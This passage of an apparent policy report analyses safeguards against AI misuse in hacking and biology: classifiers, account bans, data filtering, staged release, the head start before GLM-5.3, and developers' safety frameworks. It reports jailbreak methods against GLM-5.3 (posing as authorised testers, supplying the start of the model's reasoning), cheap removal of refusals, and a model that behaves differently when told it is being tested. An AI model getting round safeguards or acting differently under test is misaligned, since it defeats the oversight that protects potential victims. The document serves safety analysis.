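Staff and testing cost more. If the company hires five specialists at $300,000 each and pays $95,000 in bounties, the amount Anthropic paid for its early version, it spends another $1.6 million a year. That is 16% of its computing bill, but only 0.16% for a company that spends $1 billion on running its models. The specialists would also have to train a new probe for each new model. Anthropic has published most of the method, leaving out some details for security, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors. A small company could build a simpler version but probably couldn't test it as much.

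### Account checks, monitoring and bans

Besides using a classifier to screen individual exchanges, a model's host can check who is using it. Account checks range from requiring a working payment card to requiring proof of identity, and some developers reserve their most dangerous features for organisations they have vetted. Vetting lets a developer give a hospital laboratory or a security company answers that it would refuse to an anonymous user. However, identity checks also exclude legitimate users who cannot or will not prove who they are.

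Developers sometimes ban a subject for all customers instead. In December 2026, as Martin reports, Anthropic announced that no customer could use Claude for research into breaking encryption. Such a ban needs no identity checks, but it also applies to cryptographers who test encryption to improve it.

Monitoring across conversations can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, and can catch people while they are still looking for a jailbreak. The tester who found the one serious hole in Anthropic's final version needed about 30 hours, or around 3,400 attempts at the test's average pace. If the classifier had blocked a tenth of those attempts, and Anthropic had closed any account after 50 blocked requests, the attacker would have used up almost seven accounts. Getting that many accounts could be difficult under strict identity checks, but would be only a nuisance if accounts were free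 and required just an email address.

Automatic bans can remove legitimate users. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests a year, with 0.05% of them blocked, would have a request blocked about once every two years, but a chemist who sends as many and has 5% of them blocked would reach 50 blocks in a year and lose the account. The developer therefore needs staff to review bans and hear appeals, and it has to keep users' conversations long enough to review them, which some customers will not accept.

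The number of developers matters more for bans than for classifiers, because each additional developer gives a banned user another place to open an account. The new company will not know about the user's earlier attempts unless the companies share information.

Bug bounties become more effective with repetition because each reported hole gives the developer new examples for training its classifier, and it can update a hosted system without waiting for the next model. However, the reward may be less than a hole is worth to someone who wants to exploit it. The largest reward for attacking the early version of Anthropic's classifier was $15,000, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that higher payments might have produced stronger attacks.

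### Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, because people who download a model can discard its classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals.

The most direct method is data filtering. Before training, the developer uses keyword lists and classifiers to find and remove documents about, say, making pathogens more dangerous, so that the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered out dangerous biology. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text, and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,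 for example through a search tool.

The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons why filtering has limits. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so removing all of it would make a model worse at medicine or computer security. Models can also work out dangerous information by combining harmless facts. Both problems are probably worse for hacking than for biology, because finding a flaw in a program uses much the same skills as writing and repairing one.

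A developer that has already trained its model can try unlearning, which means training the model further until it no longer shows certain knowledge. This takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge often comes back after a little fine-tuning on a small dataset.

Tamper-resistant training tries to keep attackers from restoring a harmful ability by fine-tuning the model. The developer repeatedly simulates this attack, measures how far it succeeds, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does worse. The goal is a model that users can adapt for ordinary purposes but can't easily make dangerous. However, the developer must guess how attackers will train the model, and researchers who later tested early versions of the method found that modest changes to the attacker's training could defeat it. An attacker who has the weights can also keep trying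 for years, with better tools than the developer had at release.

### Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning

Since users can retrain an open-weight model, testing it as released can understate the danger. In 2025 OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published the weights of gpt-oss. According to its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

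The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" threshold for these risks in the company's safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The test is worth copying for developers because it measures what an attacker could get from the model, not just what the released version will output. But it requires a team that can train the model as well as a capable attacker could, and a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is.

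The reassuring result has also become harder to repeat. OpenAI could point to a closed model that was more capable than gpt-oss and still below its threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that by February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer could not use OpenAI's reasoning to clear an open-weight model as capable as such a system.

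Comparing a release with other open-weight models misses how small increases accumulate. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds only a little to what people can already download, but each release becomes the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 5%, the total rises by 63%. More developers mean more releases, and so more of these increases.

### Moonshot's filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro

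Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent test of data filtering in a powerful open-weight model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was weak at building exploits. In NIST's July 2026 tests, K3 failed in all 41 samples to build the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models succeeded in an average of 20.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's main training on text. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased the post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but this seems too charitable to Moonshot if the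 reinforcement learning included security tasks.

Before the release, Moonshot removed the security material from both sources and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to build an exploit that works with the software's usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

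The filter therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Another measure of the filter is how much extra work it makes for an attacker. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the unfiltered model would succeed in 54% of single attempts and the released model in 43%. An attacker using the released model could more than make up the difference with two more attempts per task. But some tasks may be beyond the released model however many attempts the attacker makes, so the filter probably hinders attackers a little more than this calculation implies.

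Two things probably limited the effect of Moonshot's filtering. General coding practice seems to teach much of what hacking requires. Moonshot also filtered only later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot's comparison does not show how quickly someone could restore the lost points by training the released model on security tasks. OpenAI's method for gpt-oss would have helped answer that.

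As Maier explains, Moonshot aimed only to keep an open-weight release from advancing the absolute frontier of cyber ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, and the released K3.1 Pro scored lower than both. For an attacker who can download either released model, the filter therefore lowered the best available score by less than five points.

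### How Kimi did in the British tests

AISI then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Even the easiest had live antivirus software on every machine and had weaker login methods switched off, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts on that network and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to separate the models. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not complete the attack. Neither model got through the hardest network.

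AISI called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so the result does not prove that the filter failed. Moonshot's test measures a narrower skill, building one exploit from a hint, while attacking a network takes a long series of steps. The unfiltered model might have done much better on the networks or about the same.

The results do show that the filter left enough ability to match a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general sale five months earlier. The comparison also makes Kimi's safeguards look stronger than they are. Faisal reports that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but ran Kimi as released, through an API (a connection that lets other software use a hosted model). Ordinary Kimi users therefore get the same access AISI had, while ordinary Anthropic customers would face classifiers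 and access limits that AISI did not.

Kimi refused none of the tasks. Moonshot could not have prevented people who download the model from removing its refusals, but refusals would still have stopped some casual users. Moonshot could also have run a misuse classifier on its own servers. Data filtering was the only protection against hacking that made a visible difference in the published tests, and the difference was small.

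### Safeguards when attackers can choose their model

If attackers can choose any model, their chance of success depends on the least protected one that is good enough for the job. Blocking the use of Mythos 5 for cyberattacks therefore does little to prevent attacks for which Kimi now works equally well. Attackers can also use GLM-5.3, whose protections are easy to bypass. Better classifiers at Anthropic or OpenAI would not remove these alternatives.

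Classifiers for biological weapons can do poorly by the same standard. In OpenAI's 2025 biology test, several open-weight models already scored close to OpenAI's best closed model. For the knowledge that test covered, a classifier that blocked 95% of attacks on Claude would have reduced total harm by much less than 95%, because attackers could have used an open-weight model instead.

Safeguards still matter as long as models without them are weaker. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 managed to do. Someone who wants that ability has to get past OpenAI's safeguards or wait for a model without them to catch up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, and AISI has estimated that they trail by a few months on cyber tasks.

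Suppose a new ability would lead to 100 attacks a month without safeguards, and classifiers on the only model that has it stop 95 of them. After five months, an open-weight model with the same ability appears, and 80 of the 95 attackers blocked each month switch to it. Over the first year, the classifiers prevent 580 of 1,200 attacks, or 48%. If the open-weight model appears after two months instead, they prevent 340, or 28%. Classifiers prevent fewer attacks when other developers catch up sooner, but they still prevent some because some blocked attackers never look for another model.

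Classifiers might also slow down developers behind the leader. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was poor at building exploits because Moonshot had trained it partly on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's classifiers had kept advanced hacking out of those answers. This is conjecture, since nobody outside Moonshot knows how much K3 learned that way. If it is right, a safeguard on the leading model also lengthens the time other developers need to catch up. But within about three months Moonshot had a much better hacking model, and the company says the improvement came from its own training data and tasks.

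## Staged release and the head start it gives defenders

When a developer widens access to a model step by step, it gains time to learn what the model can do, and defenders gain time to prepare. The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. Two researchers at Brown University published their own version of the full-sized model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The early copy probably did little harm, because GPT-2 was weak by today's standards and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. A rival that cut short the staged release of a more dangerous model could cause a great deal of harm.

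### From internal use to public weights

A complete staged release has five steps. Most companies with hosted models stop before the last one.

| Who can use the model | What the developer should do first | Can the developer reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Protect the weights from theft and confine the model's agents | Yes, unless someone steals the weights or an agent has already done damage |
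| Outside testers, such as AISI | Run its own tests for dangerous abilities | Yes, though testers keep what they have learned |
| Vetted users, such as software companies | Learn which abilities are dangerous and which defenders need them most | Mostly: it can close accounts, but users keep any exploits they have made |
| The public, through its servers | Show that its safeguards survive serious attack, and give defenders time to install the most urgent repairs | Partly: it can tighten filters, but rivals keep answers they have collected for distillation |
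| Anyone who downloads the weights | Test the model after harmful fine-tuning, and give defenders time to finish the repairs | No |

GLM-5.3 shows how final the last step is. Within days of its release, several developers had published versions with the refusals removed, according to the web host Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic's researchers made such a version on their first attempt, using about $4,400 of computing. Their version refused about 3% of harmful requests on one standard test, down from over 90%, and lost almost none of the model's ability. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, it warned that users could get round such safeguards.

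The later steps are harder to undo, so a developer should take them when it has the evidence or repairs it was waiting for, rather than on a fixed date. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks, which is enough time to run tests but not to repair much, because maintainers need about two weeks on average to write a patch for one serious flaw, and users then have to install it.

### Project Glasswing and the arrival of GLM-5.3

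Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt to use a lead in capability to give defenders a head start. The table shows time in days from the model's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, with about 50 partners |
| 22 May | 45 | Anthropic reports that the project has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities |
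| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations |
| 14 August | 129 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives security partners access |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 September | 163 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic publishes its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview |
| 30 October | 206 | Epoch AI publishes its study of attacks based on published fixes |

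The head start lasted 143 days, counting to the day anyone could download GLM-5.3. This assumes GLM-5.3 was a fair substitute for Mythos Preview, which was nearly true for building exploits. Fasano and colleagues tested both models on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

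Other testers also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

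Irregular also found that models can use memory to earn such scores. When it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the correct version makes the task easier than finding a flaw nobody has seen, which is a reason to be careful with the scores. Irregular had noticed the same thing in closed models, so it may not change the comparison with Mythos Preview much. Memory also can't explain everything, because GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser for Anthropic's team in a day's work, with less than an hour of an expert's attention.

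Anthropic's researchers got past the safeguards 64% of the time by posing as authorised security testers, 92% of the time by supplying the beginning of the model's reasoning, and 100% of the time with the edited version. The simulation did not run any code, so these rates measure how often the model complied, not how often an attack would have worked.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all its gains through post-training, as Noze's article *GLM-5.3* explains. Anyone with GLM-5.2's public weights could have attempted something similar, given enough compute and suitable tasks. That made it hard to forecast when the head start would end, because the last stage of catching up was short and relatively cheap.

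If Z.ai had kept its model on its own servers, defenders would have gained about ten weeks at most, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), but this did not end the head start because OpenAI also restricts access to such models.

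### Who gets early access

Admitting more defenders to a trusted-access programme also increases the risk that someone will misuse the tool. Glasswing began with companies whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many people. The second group had to meet security requirements before joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use its access during the head start. The chance that at least one does so is then 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. These numbers are made up, and a leaked account is much less serious than leaked weights because Anthropic can close the account. But the increase in risk with each added partner helps explain why a developer would start with a small group and set conditions for a larger one.

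The organisations that joined later also had less time, with 87 days between 2 June and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Everyone outside the programme had no head start with Mythos Preview and depended on the partners and Anthropic to find flaws in the software they used. Z.ai's complaint that a few companies control the best defensive tools has some merit here, because a small security team may protect a hospital or town council that no partner is thinking about.

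Anthropic offered some of these people less powerful alternatives. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its other models without certain safeguards that would block legitimate work. For business customers, it also released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders early access to its models.

### Was 143 days long enough?

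A head start has to give defenders enough time to find a flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days after discovering it. If a patch is ready sooner, they disclose the flaw about 45 days after the patch is ready, so that users have time to update. If the patch takes two weeks to write and users get 45 days to install it, repairing one flaw takes 59 days from when the maintainer starts work.

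The original partners could therefore have found a flaw as late as 30 June, 84 days into the project, and still have repaired it before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Organisations that joined on 2 June had 28 days to find a flaw in time, or none if the repair took the full 90 days.

That calculation is for one flaw, but Mythos Preview found so many that repairs had to queue. Suppose a small open-source project can fix one serious flaw every two weeks. In 143 days it can fix ten. If Anthropic sends it 40 reports, 30 flaws are still open when the attackers get their model, and finding another 40 would not have made the project's users any safer.

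By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, already short of time and swamped with poor AI-written reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

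Only 75 patches came out in the first 45 days, and at that rate the other 455 would have taken nine more months. Anthropic expected the pace to pick up because most of the reports were recent, and its count probably missed patches released without a public notice. Garrity later counted only 217 fixes seven months into the project, which suggests that many were still outstanding, though that count may also have missed some unannounced patches.

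Companies that could change their own code, without first getting a volunteer to read a report, did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a model that anyone could buy. For open-source software, more maintainers would probably have helped more than a better model or a longer wait. Anthropic has since formed a partnership to help maintainers handle the reports.

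### When a published fix helps attackers

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. An open-source project usually publishes a fix in its code before it sends the update to users, and a skilled attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. Security researchers call the time between the two the patch gap. It used to matter less because turning a fix into an attack took a lot of time and expertise.

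*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 had changed that. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within two days and for about $1,000 of computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

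The price is a little misleading, because Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total preparing and running the Firefox experiments. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after comparable spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious web page. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

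Even so, the result changes how a head start should end. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and used it unusually well, yet GLM-5.3 could still attack Mozilla's browser by using the published fixes. When a project publishes fixes for hundreds of flaws, each fix gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose a fix is public for seven days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw. Users would be exposed for five days. Cutting the wait to three days would leave them exposed for one, so reducing the wait by just over half would remove four-fifths of the exposure. However, GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours. Against an attacker that fast, the same change would cut the exposure from six and a half days to two and a half.

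Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This is harder for projects that do all their work in public. Secrecy may also not help for long, because models are getting better at reading a finished program and working out what changed. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, whose source code is not public.

### Did the end of the head start cause serious harm?

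In a post of 6 October, Lambert argued that events had already tested the warnings about Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. GLM-5.3 made much the same ability available to everyone, and after more than a month nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it. Lambert added that most attacks on public record had involved closed models.

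One good reply to this is that the public record of criminal use would consist mostly of cases involving closed models even if attackers preferred open ones. The company that hosts Claude or ChatGPT may see a criminal using it and publish a report, but no company sees what a criminal does with GLM-5.3 on a private machine. Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models criminals can run privately could help them throughout an attack, from breaking into a network to staying hidden in it.

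Lambert also wrote only about 39 days after the weights were released, and the following weeks were much worse. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) covers eight sets of flaws and incidents from roughly one week in October. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities that attackers soon used. A group with suspected links to China used AI-assisted exploits to take full control of 25 servers, then targeted a US government environment, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Attackers who accessed passwords and login secrets at a European government body also left signs of using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). But such signs rarely show which model an attacker used, so these cases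 neither support nor refute Lambert's point about GLM-5.3.

September's calm is weaker evidence for Lambert's broader claim that the world would have coped if Mythos had leaked in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for 143 days and had fixed some of the flaws that an attacker could have found in April. If September was calm because of those fixes, the calm is evidence that the head start helped. The low number of publicly recorded fixes weakens this argument, although the 271 fixes to Firefox alone show that the public count is incomplete or covers something narrower.

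The early warnings still look exaggerated. An exploit is one step in an attack, and attackers also need a target, a way in and something to gain. Axios noted in June that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos, so withholding the model could not prevent their discovery. Lambert reported at the end of October that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and took this as a sign that the system was working. The evidence so far fits a costly rise in ordinary attacks and repairs better than a disaster or no effect, and Lambert expects the full answer to take years.

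If that is right, a head start is worth having only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Five months of restricted access disadvantaged legitimate users, and almost all of the benefit came from the repairs people made in that time.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and have not named the algorithms or revealed their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

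The case for withholding details is stronger for a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm than for a bug in a browser. A browser's maker can patch the bug and send the update to everyone. Replacing an algorithm requires a change to every program and device that uses it, by whoever is responsible for each, and two machines can communicate using the new one only if both support it. If the weakness affects encryption, replacing the algorithm also won't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

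But secrecy protects people only as long as every finder keeps the secret. Two companies reached similar results at about the same time without sharing them, which suggests that a third with a comparable model could too. Each additional finder makes it more likely that one will publish the method, sell it or have it stolen, just as each additional developer makes it more likely that one will have weak safeguards. Leaks can also be accidental. One of the October incidents on Silcock's list began when somebody posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

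Both companies have brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which ends almost seven months after the announcement. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so models that anyone can download might be able to find the same weaknesses at around the time these two companies finish switching. Open-weight models could take longer, since Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models. Organisations with old equipment and few engineers will take longer to switch than two of the world's richest AI companies.

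Rivals now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Complete silence would have been worse for defenders, who would have had no new reason to hurry. Announcing that a weakness exists while keeping the method private is a reasonable compromise, though how much time it gives defenders depends on other developers. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

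### Keeping a model for internal use only

A developer can also stop at the first step and not let outsiders use the model, so criminals cannot jailbreak it and rivals cannot train on its answers. This may be the right choice for a while if the model has an ability that is hard to defend against, such as breaking widely used cryptography.

How much a delay in release helps defenders depends on how the developer uses the model in the meantime. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, Mozilla could not have used it to find those 271 flaws, and GLM-5.3's users could have searched for them in August. The 143 days would have brought little benefit to anyone outside the company. A developer can still help by searching for flaws itself and reporting them, as Anthropic did for open-source projects, but its staff know less about other companies' systems than the people who run those systems.

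An internal model can still cause harm. The AI agents that hacked outside companies in 2026 were running in developers' own test environments. Staff may give an internal model more freedom than it would have with customers, including access to the company's code and computers, where a misaligned model could do the most harm. An employee could misuse it, and thieves would have more reason to target it because they could not get the same ability elsewhere.

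Outsiders also lose the chance to notice problems when a company keeps a model private. Peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is in a test. It could discover this only because Anthropic had released the model commercially. A company can still invite outsiders to test a private model, and it should do so before its own staff come to rely on the model, because a bad result would be harder to act on after that.

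The strongest objection to staged release is that it can concentrate power. A company with a private model can use it to speed up its own research and build a better one while everybody else works with weaker tools. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The argument applies more strongly to a model that nobody outside one company can use, and whose abilities the public may not know about.

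Competition also makes it hard for a company to keep its best model for internal use only. The company gives up income that would pay for the next model, and it loses customers to any rival that releases something similar. If the rival's model has good safeguards, the company may as well release its own with equally good ones. If the rival publishes its model's weights, anyone can use the same abilities, and by still withholding its own model the company mostly keeps it from people who would have used it for defence.

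## Safety frameworks and promises that depend on competitors

A safety framework is meant to set out in advance when a developer will restrict a model, delay it or stop training it. The developer writes its own framework and can usually change it at will, although some laws now require large developers to publish one. Several frameworks also let a developer consider how well competitors protect their models, so its own safeguards can depend on what those competitors do.

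### How a framework works

A developer first decides which threats its framework will cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for including a threat. The harm must be plausible, testable, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI applies the framework to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers large-scale manipulation.

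OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each threat. A model at the "High" level makes an existing kind of attack significantly easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it without strong safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

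The developer then tests its models against the thresholds. Their abilities can grow between tests, so Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each critical threshold to give itself time to prepare. It also tries to test models with the extra tools and computing power that users are likely to add.

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds protections, checks how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Finally, the developer publishes at least part of the results.

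### One threshold, from test to protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

It is hard to test how much biological risk a model poses. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its safety framework, it explained that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial of practical laboratory work, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also come out before such studies finish.

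In May 2025, Anthropic chose to act as if the threshold might have been crossed and switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It now promises to keep them at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. They include classifiers no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, bug bounties, and security controls against theft of the weights.

The policy sets no pass mark for these protections. Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it. This approach copes better with new attacks than a fixed checklist would, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, so each one that follows the recommendation could end up with its own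 standard.

Finally, Anthropic describes the threat, the test results and the protections in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. If the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

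OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is similar, but it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Small increases in help add up over many developers' releases, and a comparison with only the latest release would miss most of the total. The fixed date keeps competitors' releases from moving the threshold, although a company can still relax the protections that the threshold calls for.

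### Who has adopted a framework

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI soon followed, and Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. Later that month, at an AI safety summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised to publish their own frameworks.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Besides the first three, they are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in early 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Bengio and colleagues had already found at least as many by November 2025, so the number seems to have levelled off after more than doubling in 2025.

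The companies without a framework matter more than the number that have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had promised in Seoul to publish one and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu is Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 ended the head start from Mythos Preview. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework, and Moonshot is not on METR's list either.

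Frameworks are common among the companies that reach a dangerous ability first and rare among the followers that have published the most capable open-weight models. A company can protect its models without a framework, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. But nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what would make it wait, or for how long.

### What the frameworks promise

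Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them.

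Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since aviation had decades to develop its practices, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. A framework that combined the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some of the companies' lowest scores were in fundamental areas. Nine of the twelve scored zero for having a process to find risks they had not already thought of. All twelve scored below 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score for protections against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. That is worrying because the risk of accidents adds up across developers.

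These grades assess companies' written frameworks rather than their safety. A company with good unpublished practices scores badly if its framework is short, and a company can score well even if it breaks its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card its framework called for, and published one only later. The grades are also a poor measure of a framework's quality, since a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful.

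The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas in the edition that Stelling and colleagues cite. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta's framework describes specific ways that an attack could unfold, but the index also counts evidence beyond the framework. The index is probably the better guide to how a company will behave, though the framework's wording matters more for judging what outsiders can hold the company to.

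### Do later adopters write weaker frameworks?

The first three companies to adopt safety frameworks score 29% on average, and the nine that adopted them later score 16%. If newcomers keep writing weaker frameworks, the typical promise will get weaker as developers multiply, even if no company weakens its own.

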